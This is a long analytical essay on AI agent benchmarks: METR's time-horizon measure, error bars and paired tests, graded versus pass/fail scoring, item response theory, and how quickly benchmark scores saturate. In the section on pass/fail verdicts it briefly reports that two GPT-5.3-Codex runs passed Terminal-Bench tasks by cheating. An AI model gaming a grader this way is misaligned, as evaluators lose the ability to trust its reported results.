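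Actual scores are close to this. A commenter on the post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and the older model o3 about 66%. Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. So on a benchmark with a wide range of task lengths, a gain of five points could mean an agent can handle tasks twice as long. On a benchmark where all tasks take about two hours, doubling the horizon would raise a 50% score to about 64%, using GPT-5's slope.

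An agent with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. Measuring difficulty in human time gives the scale a unit, but that unit doesn't mean the same thing at every point on the scale.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures and compared it with the time the task takes a person. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.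 For the strongest models, METR's curve nearly matches the more flexible curves. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be other flat stretches, or steep ones, among longer tasks.

### Too few long tasks

In the original set, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range where the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. In shash42's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and none of the six that take two to four. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had been wary of training models in cybersecurity because it can be misused. The model may therefore have failed because of the tasks' subject rather than their length, and six tasks are too few to tell.

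METR's staff largely accept this criticism. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of a list of reasons people overrate or misinterpret the measure. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the November update added longer ones.

A few tasks can still change the result a lot. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had never completed, and on three others the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

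A model's results on easy tasks also affect its horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This is because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which stretches it out at the long end. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, so at the edge of the data, a model's horizon depends partly on the choice of curve.

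The main obstacle to having more long tasks is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including task design.

### How reliable the human times are

Because of this cost, METR often has to estimate how long a task takes. The enlarged set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. Across all 228 tasks, 29% of the human times are expert values.

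The times are noisy even when people have done the tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. To estimate this effect, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests that correcting for the noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

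Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone works on a task for five hours and fails, the task probably takes longer than five hours, but METR's average doesn't use that information. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The two corrections are similar in size and could roughly cancel, but neither is precise enough to confirm that.

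ErnestScribbler also found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%, and that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the trend.

### Software tasks that laboratories train for

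HCAST's task descriptions are public, and many of the tasks that take a person between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. Shash42 argues that a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, even unintentionally, because AI companies want their models to be good at this work anyway.

METR keeps most of the tasks and solutions private, which makes it hard for a model to memorize the answers. It also asked Anthropic about the public tasks after Opus 4.6's large drop, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of them. METR thinks a more likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization, which the RE-Bench tasks require.

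This is a good answer to the suspicion of memorization, but shash42's main concern is practice on similar work. A model that improves through practice is better at such tasks, so its horizon isn't wrong, but it may not have improved as much at everything else. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that the acceleration may not be general, since laboratories have targeted these fields and can check answers automatically.

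METR doesn't present the horizon as a measure of all work. Its follow-up research found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a separate machine-learning benchmark, though it used a language model to estimate how long the tasks would take people. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that benchmark and says they depend on which people and problems are compared.

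In some fields, human time may be the wrong measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little relation to agents' success on video-understanding tasks, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work. If a benchmark in such a field reports that its tasks take people two hours on average, a reader learns how much labor an agent's success might save, but very little about how hard the tasks are for the agent.

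## How small a difference a benchmark can detect

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the one with the higher score may not be the better agent. A benchmark contains only a limited selection of tasks, and a different selection of the same kind might have reversed their order. How large a lead must be to show that one agent is better depends mainly on the number of tasks and on how often the agents get different results on the same task.

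### The error around a single score

People usually want to know how an agent would do on tasks like those in the benchmark, not only on those particular ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the tasks as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the agent's score and its success rate on the whole pool. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ tasks with one run each, it is

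$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.09 at 90%, so the standard error is largest for scores near 50%. At 50%, it is 5.3 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 40% to 60% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from about 46% to 54% on SWE-bench Verified.

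The formula works badly on small benchmarks. If an agent passes all of 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the agent might fail other tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this kind of formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

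Repeating each task reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. Five runs per task cut the standard error by more than half if an agent has an even chance on every task, but not at all if it always solves the same half. Miller also works through a case in between, where the agent's chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 89 tasks, five runs of each would lower the standard error from 5.3 to 3.6 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 3.1. An evaluator who treated the 445 runs as 445 separate tasks would underestimate the standard error at 2.4 points.

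### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose one agent passes 250 of 500 tasks (50%) and another passes 265 (53%). If they got different results on only 25 tasks, the second agent must have passed 20 of those and failed 5. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 250 comparisons. If they got different results on 215 tasks, the split is 115 to 100, and equally good agents would produce one at least that uneven about one time in three. The scores are the same in both cases, but only the 20-to-5 split is good evidence that the second agent is better.

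This is McNemar's test, which ignores every task that both agents pass or both fail. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest difference that the test will detect 80% of the time. If $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two agents differ, it is approximately

$$\text{detectable difference} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The test can still detect smaller differences, but it will miss them more often.

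Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that leading models' scores on individual questions have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. If the same holds for agents that score about 50%, two of them will differ on 15% to 35% of tasks. With one run per task, the detectable differences are then:

| Number of tasks | Standard error of one score | Detectable difference from overall scores | Detectable difference task by task |
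|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 5.3 points | 21 points | 12 to 18 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 8.9 points | 4.9 to 7.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 6.3 points | 3.4 to 5.2 points |

A lead of 10 points between two moderate scores on 89 tasks could easily be luck. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, in real data from 40 pairs of models, comparing results task by task required fewer questions than comparing overall scores, by a median factor of 2.15.

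Running each question more than once also helps a benchmark detect smaller differences. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

None of this covers differences in how evaluators ran the test, and adding more tasks wouldn't remove the error they cause. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same model and scaffold on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and changed only the computing resources, such as memory. The score was 6 points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest. Some of the extra successes came from approaches that need a lot of memory, so the strict setting favored agents that write lean code. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

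### Ten leading agents in one tier

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (November 2026), Dong and colleagues used task-by-task comparisons to sort the top ten agents on each of three leaderboards into tiers. They worked down from the top score, comparing each agent with the best one in the current tier and starting a new tier whenever the difference was significant. The test covers all pairs together and keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%.

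The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified form one tier, as do the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, two of the seven agents with task-level data form a tier above the other five. No two agents next to each other in the rankings differ significantly on any of the three benchmarks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the method detects a difference of about 6.3 points 80% of the time. When Dong and colleagues gave it ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart, it put each in its own tier. But in the current top ten, the largest gap between neighbors is 1.4 points, and the whole group spans only 3.6 points. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers.

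The number of tiers is also uncertain. When Dong and colleagues drew new random samples of the 500 tasks, the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time. Agents in the same tier may also differ by an amount that only a larger benchmark could detect.

Stricter SWE-bench tests change the ranking of the leading 30 agents and shrink the top tier from 23 agents to 5, but they still do not separate any agent from the one ranked next to it. Broad rankings are much more stable. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re fixed 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged.

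*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why 500 tasks separate the leading agents so poorly. In its July 2026 data, the top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks, and none of them solved 51 others. Only the remaining 164 tasks, about a third, could distinguish between any of the ten.

Terminal-Bench, now at version 4.0, drops tasks that all the latest models solve in five out of five runs. Removing such shared tasks saves money but doesn't make the comparison more sensitive, because McNemar's test already leaves them out. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 agents on 209 informative tasks, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but none of the 29 neighboring pairs became distinguishable.

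Detecting the difference between a typical pair of agents near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. The method works when agents' scores are further apart. On the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, the 24 agents tested score between 0.2% and 52.6%, and 14 of the 23 neighboring pairs differ significantly.

### What a pass/fail verdict discards

In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The grader measures how long the new query takes, passes it if the time is below a threshold, and discards the time. An agent whose query barely meets the threshold gets the same credit as one whose query is ten times faster.

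Dong and colleagues tested how much this matters by rescoring existing runs. Their main example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which there is always room for a better solution. Its official score is the average contest performance, which separates the top ten models into three tiers. They then scored the same runs in three other ways:

- With a pass for matching the median human contestant and a fail otherwise, the top ten form one tier. Five models pass 39 of the 40 contests.
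- With partial credit up to the median human and nothing extra beyond, they still form one tier.
- With credit that keeps rising beyond the median human, they form three tiers again.

Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, so a score capped at the median human level hides most of the differences between the best models. With only 40 tasks, the count of three is less certain than the finding that there are at least two.

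People usually respond to such a benchmark by making it harder. Requiring the model to match the contest winner separates the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 then score zero on every contest. Setting the bar for each contest at the level that half the older models reach leaves the top ten newer models tied. Each pass/fail bar distinguishes agents within a limited range of ability, and moving the bar shifts that range. Using six bars per contest, which amounts to a rough graded score, separates the newer models into three tiers and the older ones into two.

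Dong and colleagues also reran part of Terminal-Bench 2.0. They chose 13 tasks whose graders measure a quantity, and changed the tests only so that they would print that quantity. Four models each attempted every task three times, making 156 runs. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes, and GPT-5.3-Codex had fewer.

The three tied models produced work of very different quality. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two, about the same as the reference solution.

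 On a task to reconstruct a neural network, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a difference of almost 40 times.

This is strong evidence that models with the same pass rate can differ greatly on particular tasks, but weaker evidence about which model is better overall. The printed quantities separated only one more pair of models than the passes did, Opus 5 and Gemini, and that difference disappeared when Dong and colleagues looked only at passing runs. Unusual values also made two GPT-5.3-Codex runs stand out, both of which had passed by cheating.

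### A score with room above the reference

Evaluators have to convert quantities such as seconds, errors and contest points to one scale before averaging them over many tasks. Dong and colleagues derive a formula for this conversion, the clipped log-ratio. Let $J$ be the measured quantity, with higher values better, $J_{\text{base}}$ the value for a simple baseline, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ the value for a strong reference solution.

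1. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it should use only the ratio $x = J/J_{\text{base}}$.
2. Successive improvements should add up. Making a program twice as fast and then three times as fast again should earn as much as making it six times as fast at once, so $f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$.
3. The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, $f(x) = k\log x$.
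4. The reference should score 1 on every task, so $k = 1/\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})$.
5. Results below the baseline score 0, and no task can contribute more than 3.

Let $G$ be 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it isn't. The score for a run is then

$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

If an expert made a program 4 times as fast, agents would get these scores:

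| Agent's speedup | Clipped log-ratio | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 |
| 16 times | 2 | 5 |
| 256 times | 3 (4 before clipping) | 85 |

In the linear score, which measures the agent's improvement over the baseline relative to the expert's, one very high result can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks account for 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score.

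The clip keeps a task with a weak reference from counting too much toward the total score. On one task in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code optimization, the expert's code is only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a clip, that task would make up a third of the total score. The limit of 3 is a convention, but it affects only 4% of ALE-Bench runs, and changing it makes little difference there.

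The second step is the most debatable, because it treats equal ratios as equally valuable. Cutting a query from 60 seconds to 30 earns the same credit as cutting it from 2 seconds to 1, though a user might care only about the first. A graded score of 0.5 could mean that the agent got halfway to the reference on every task, rather than reaching it on half of them.

### Where graded credit doesn't help

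The same rescoring on five benchmarks gave mixed results. The last three columns show the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven on SWE-fficiency:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
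| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

Few runs on METR's tasks beat the reference, and METR's released scores are capped at the reference level, so giving credit for how far a run beats it would add nothing. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already separates the top models well. Graded credit separates them slightly less well, because a few extreme contest results add noise.

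Many tasks have only one correct end state. For example, a customer-service agent either cancels the right booking or doesn't. Dong and colleagues found no tasks with a measured quantity in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. Designers can give partial credit for intermediate results, as *OSWorld 2.0* does to distinguish an agent that makes no progress from one that misses only a final check, but two agents that both finish the task will still tie.

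### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare people who took different tests, takes another approach. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$. The chance that agent $i$ passes task $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. METR uses the same S-shaped curve for time horizons, but bases difficulty on human working time instead of the agents' results.

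The fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results at once. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that a task's failure rate isn't enough to measure its difficulty, because the rate also depends on how capable the models that attempted it were. Similarly, a moderate score depends on how hard the tasks were. Suppose two agents each score 50% on different benchmarks, and the second agent's tasks are all one unit harder. The fitted model predicts that the second agent would pass 73% of the first agent's tasks.

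If every agent attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their pass rates. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted it to results from 250 security tasks, each of which every agent attempted four times. The model couldn't separate the four best agents, and neither could ordinary error bars. But it also estimated that even the strongest agent had less than a 50% chance of passing on each of 66 tasks, and that three groups of agents had a 77%, 61% and 42% chance of passing a task of median difficulty.

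*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) extends the statistical model to agents by treating an agent's ability as the sum of a contribution from its language model and a contribution from its scaffold. Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many language models and scaffolds do, so Ge and colleagues can put several leaderboards on one scale.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) adds a third part for how well a particular model and scaffold work together. Among 143 submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0, differences between models account for 88% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 8%, and particular combinations for 4%. The scaffold share is small mainly because the models differ so much, so it is consistent with the large scaffold effects in controlled tests. If an agent with an average scaffold has a 50% chance of solving a task, a scaffold one standard deviation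 better would raise that chance to about 62%.

The split is much less certain on SWE-bench Verified, because 93 of the 111 models appear with only one scaffold. Developers also choose which scaffolds to submit, so neither result shows the effect of switching scaffolds.

Item response theory can also reduce the number of tasks needed to test an agent. Bulut simulated an adaptive test, which always picks the task whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the agent's ability. After 25 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the predicted full score was off by 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 for the raw pass rate on 25 random tasks. The adaptive test is accurate enough to place a new agent roughly, but not to separate neighboring agents 1.4 points apart.

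The method needs results from many agents. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks often lack the kind of data the method was designed for. Exams usually have many test takers and few questions, while benchmarks have the reverse. According to Bulut's summary of their work, estimates of task difficulty are poor with only 30 test takers.

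### Scores in the middle and near the top

The Rasch model also shows why moderate scores are useful for comparing agents even though their standard errors are the largest. Suppose a benchmark has 500 equally difficult tasks, and an agent's ability increases by 0.3 units:

| Starting score | Standard error | Gain in score | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 points | 7.4 points | 3.3 |
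| 80% | 1.8 points | 4.4 points | 2.4 |
| 95% | 1.0 points | 1.2 points | 1.3 |

Near the top of a benchmark's scale, the error in a score shrinks, but the gain in score from a given improvement in ability shrinks faster. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, which gives 2.3 times as much information about a median agent's ability as about a top-ten agent's.

More tasks, repeated runs and task-by-task comparisons are therefore usually worth the cost for agents with moderate scores. Item response theory helps most when the agents attempted different tasks or the budget allows only a short test. Graded credit matters less for these agents, though it can reveal differences among failed runs, as it does on SWE-fficiency.

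Adding more tasks of the same kind does little to distinguish the top agents, and item response theory can favor tasks that don't distinguish them at all. Liu and colleagues found that the tasks on which the top ten agents all get the same result look especially informative in a model fitted to all 134 agents, because those tasks separate strong agents from weak ones. If the tasks measure a quantity and agents often beat the reference, graded credit can separate the leaders without new tasks. Otherwise, the designers need tasks that only some of the leading agents can solve.

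## How long a moderate score lasts

Designers who want tasks that only some leading agents can solve usually test current models on a large pool of tasks and discard the ones those models pass. This is partly why the first scores on a new benchmark are low or moderate. The top score then tends to rise quickly. An agent that scored 50% last year still scores 50% on the same tasks, but the best agent available today may score 80%.

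### Tasks that current models fail

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) gives the usual reason for this selection: if models nearly solve a benchmark at release, it can't show much about the next generation.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a set of written questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI said it had discarded some tasks because its own models got them right, and that it expected this to bias the test somewhat against those models. GPT-5.2 still came first, with 77% on olympiad-style questions and 25% on research-style ones. OpenAI said these results left headroom, but some of that headroom comes from discarding tasks its models could answer.

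In *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the same for an agent benchmark. In each task, the agent gets a command line and a large collection of workplace documents, and has to work out a number from several of them. The team tried the candidate questions on GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models, and dropped any that all three answered correctly. On the 362 questions that remained after this and later checks, the best agent scored 59.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.7%.

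GPT-5.5 had passed every question that this filter removed, so it would probably have scored higher on the unfiltered pool. If the filter removed a share $r$ of the pool and the model scores $s$ on the rest, its score on the whole pool is

$$r + (1-r)s$$

If half of the questions had gone this way, the filter would have turned a score of 77% into one of 55%.

Other benchmark designers filter out easy tasks more strictly. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks on which leading models scored consistently well, and kept only the most difficult groups. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) started with 6,627 tasks from existing benchmarks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models passed in at most six of 18 attempts. Filtering this way also keeps broken tasks, since agents fail those too. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken, including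 four that wait for simulated events the software never triggers.

Filtering on a single attempt can also make an agent's score rise later without any improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of 200 tasks, and the designers drop the 100 it happens to pass. It scored zero on the remaining 100, but it will pass about 50 of them next time, raising its score to 50%. Making 18 attempts per task largely avoids this.

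The choice of tasks can affect a score more than several generations of models. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scores 83.8% on version 2.1 of the benchmark and 33.8% on version 3.0, which has harder and more varied tasks.

### Why scores rise fastest in the middle

On METR's S-shaped curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ passes tasks of length $t$ with odds of

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

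So on tasks of a fixed length, every doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by the same factor.

GPT-5's 50% horizon in August 2025 was 2.45 doublings longer than its 80% horizon (137 minutes against 25). Take a set of tasks that such an agent passes half the time. For a later agent to pass 80% of them, its 80% horizon has to reach the length of those tasks, which means growing by 2.45 doublings. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, so this takes

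$$2.45 \times 3.6 \approx 8.8 \text{ months}$$

In that time the odds of success go from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1. If the pace and the slope of the curve stay the same, the odds quadruple again in every later period of the same length:

| Months | Best agent's score | Points gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | |
| 9 | 20% | 14 |
| 18 | 50% | 30 |
| 26 | 80% | 30 |
| 35 | 94% | 14 |
| 44 | 98.5% | 4 |

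The same gain in ability adds 30 percentage points to a score in the middle of the scale and 4 to a score near the top. The best agents would move through the moderate range, from 30% to 70%, in about 11 months.

This calculation depends on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot:

- All the tasks take people about the same time. On METR's own set, which runs from seconds to 30 hours, each doubling of the horizon adds only about 6 points, so a gain of 30 points would take about 18 months.
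- The recent pace continues and applies to these tasks. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, going from 50% to 80% would take 17 months. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend beyond programming and mathematics.
- The slope is right. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in the human times might raise 80% horizons by about 20% and lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%. If both corrections applied to GPT-5, the nine months would shrink to six, but both are very uncertain.
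- Difficulty rises steadily with human time, which Nguyen and Fithian found isn't true for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.
- An agent can pass every task. Faulty tasks would put the top of the curve below 100%.

### How fast scores have actually risen

The table compares the rise in the best score on five benchmarks with the time that the curve predicts for tasks of equal length:

| Benchmark | Rise in the best score | Actual time | Predicted time |
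|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 months | 17 months |
| FrontierMath | 40% to 94% | about 9 months | 20 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64.9% to 82.0% | 6 months | 6 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% to 80.9% | 6 months | 2 months |
| METR's tasks | 66% to 75% | 7 months | 3 months |

The SWE-bench Pro scores come from OpenAI. If the odds rose steadily over those eight months, the best score was in the moderate range for only about five of them. Some of the rise may come from better scaffolds or from models having memorized the original fixes. FrontierMath is a mathematics test, so its scores are some evidence about pace but little evidence about agents. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* records Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores from October 2025 to April 2026. These fit the prediction well, though one match among five could be luck.

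Among the agent benchmarks in this group, scores on METR's tasks stayed moderate the longest. The table shows the rise from o3, released in April 2025, to Claude Opus 4.5, released that November with a horizon three times as long. The tasks vary so much in length that at any time many are easy for the best model and many are far too long for it, and only those in between can change the score. At 6 points per doubling of the horizon, going from 30% to 70% takes nearly seven doublings, or about four years if the horizon doubles every seven months.

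Forecasters have often expected scores to rise more slowly than they did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that.

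Todd gives two reasons. He had expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow partway back to the older trend, and he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. On the S-shaped curve, each of those steps roughly doubles the odds. A forecaster who projects a steady number of points per year from a low score will miss the steep part of the curve.

Forecasts of time horizons have a more mixed record. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least one attempt. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and doubted that METR could measure horizons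 that long. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is much closer to the January forecast than to the March one, although different tasks could have given a different figure.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped write and found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

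### What predicts saturation

As leading agents approach the top of a benchmark, their scores bunch together. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 60 text-based benchmarks, some of them for agents. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow, and stagnated when the scores are alike but not close to that limit. If the leaders all score 50%, they may share a weakness that a later model will overcome, or the benchmark may be too noisy to separate them.

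Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models, $s_1 - s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

The index is close to 1 when noise could explain the gap between the models' scores and close to 0 when the models clearly differ. The study counts 0.7 or above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks were in that range.

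That count depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, it treats a benchmark with $n$ tasks as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model scores 80% on 500 tasks and the fifth scores 76%. The index is then 0.90, but it would be 0.10 with all 500 tasks counted. Akhtar and colleagues found that counting every task hardly changes the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same category, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate sooner than about how many have saturated. The index also uses only the gap between the leaders, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

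Age and number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Saturation was higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with more tasks, though the effect of size is partly built into the index, because more tasks mean a smaller standard error. Age on its own had a weak effect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant.

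Private test sets, open-ended answers and avoiding templates made no reliable difference to how saturated a benchmark was. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, so the evidence on them is limited. The finding is still plausible, because keeping tasks secret stops models from memorizing them but doesn't stop models from getting better at that kind of task. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

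The scoring rule matters too. Dong and colleagues calculated a similar index, on which the ALE-Bench programming contests fell from 1.00 to 0.03 when runs earned credit for beating the median human.

### Replacing a benchmark resets the score

AI companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark that no longer separates their models. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards (the reports that companies publish with new models) for flagship models from seven companies between 2024 and 2026. On average, only a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with those for the company's previous flagship, meaning that they used the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and scaffold. SWE-bench Verified last appeared in one of these cards in April 2026, when the top ten agents solved 76% to 80% of its tasks.

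New versions of a single benchmark cause the same problem. The top score on Terminal-Bench fell from about 84% to 34% between versions 2.1 and 3.0, although no agent had become worse. Version 4.0 then changed the time limits and computing resources and removed eight tasks. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show which old results still count. A change in the first number means evaluators have to run the agents again, a change in the second means they only have to regrade the old runs, and a change in the third leaves the old results valid.

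This turnover helps explain why the best agents seem to keep scoring around 50%. Each new set of tasks is built around what current models fail at, so moderate scores keep appearing in announcements even as agents improve.

### Whether the last points are slower

Fast gains in the middle of the scale may matter less than they seem to if the remaining points come slowly and most of the practical value depends on them. Most of the value does depend on them when nobody checks the work along the way. Suppose a job requires ten tasks to all succeed, and the agent's chances on each are independent. An agent that passes 50% of such tasks completes about 0.1% of jobs. The share of jobs completed rises to 11% at a pass rate of 80%, 54% at 94%, and 86% at 98.5%.

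The last points come slowly if one counts points gained, but not if one counts failures removed. On the S-shaped curve, going from 80% to 94% takes as long as going from 50% to 80% and adds about half as many points. But the failure rate falls by more than a factor of three, from 20% to 6%, compared with a factor of 2.5 for the earlier step. A company that pays for each failure wouldn't notice a slowdown. These predictions are less certain than those for the middle of the curve, because 80% horizons already depend a lot on the choice of curve.

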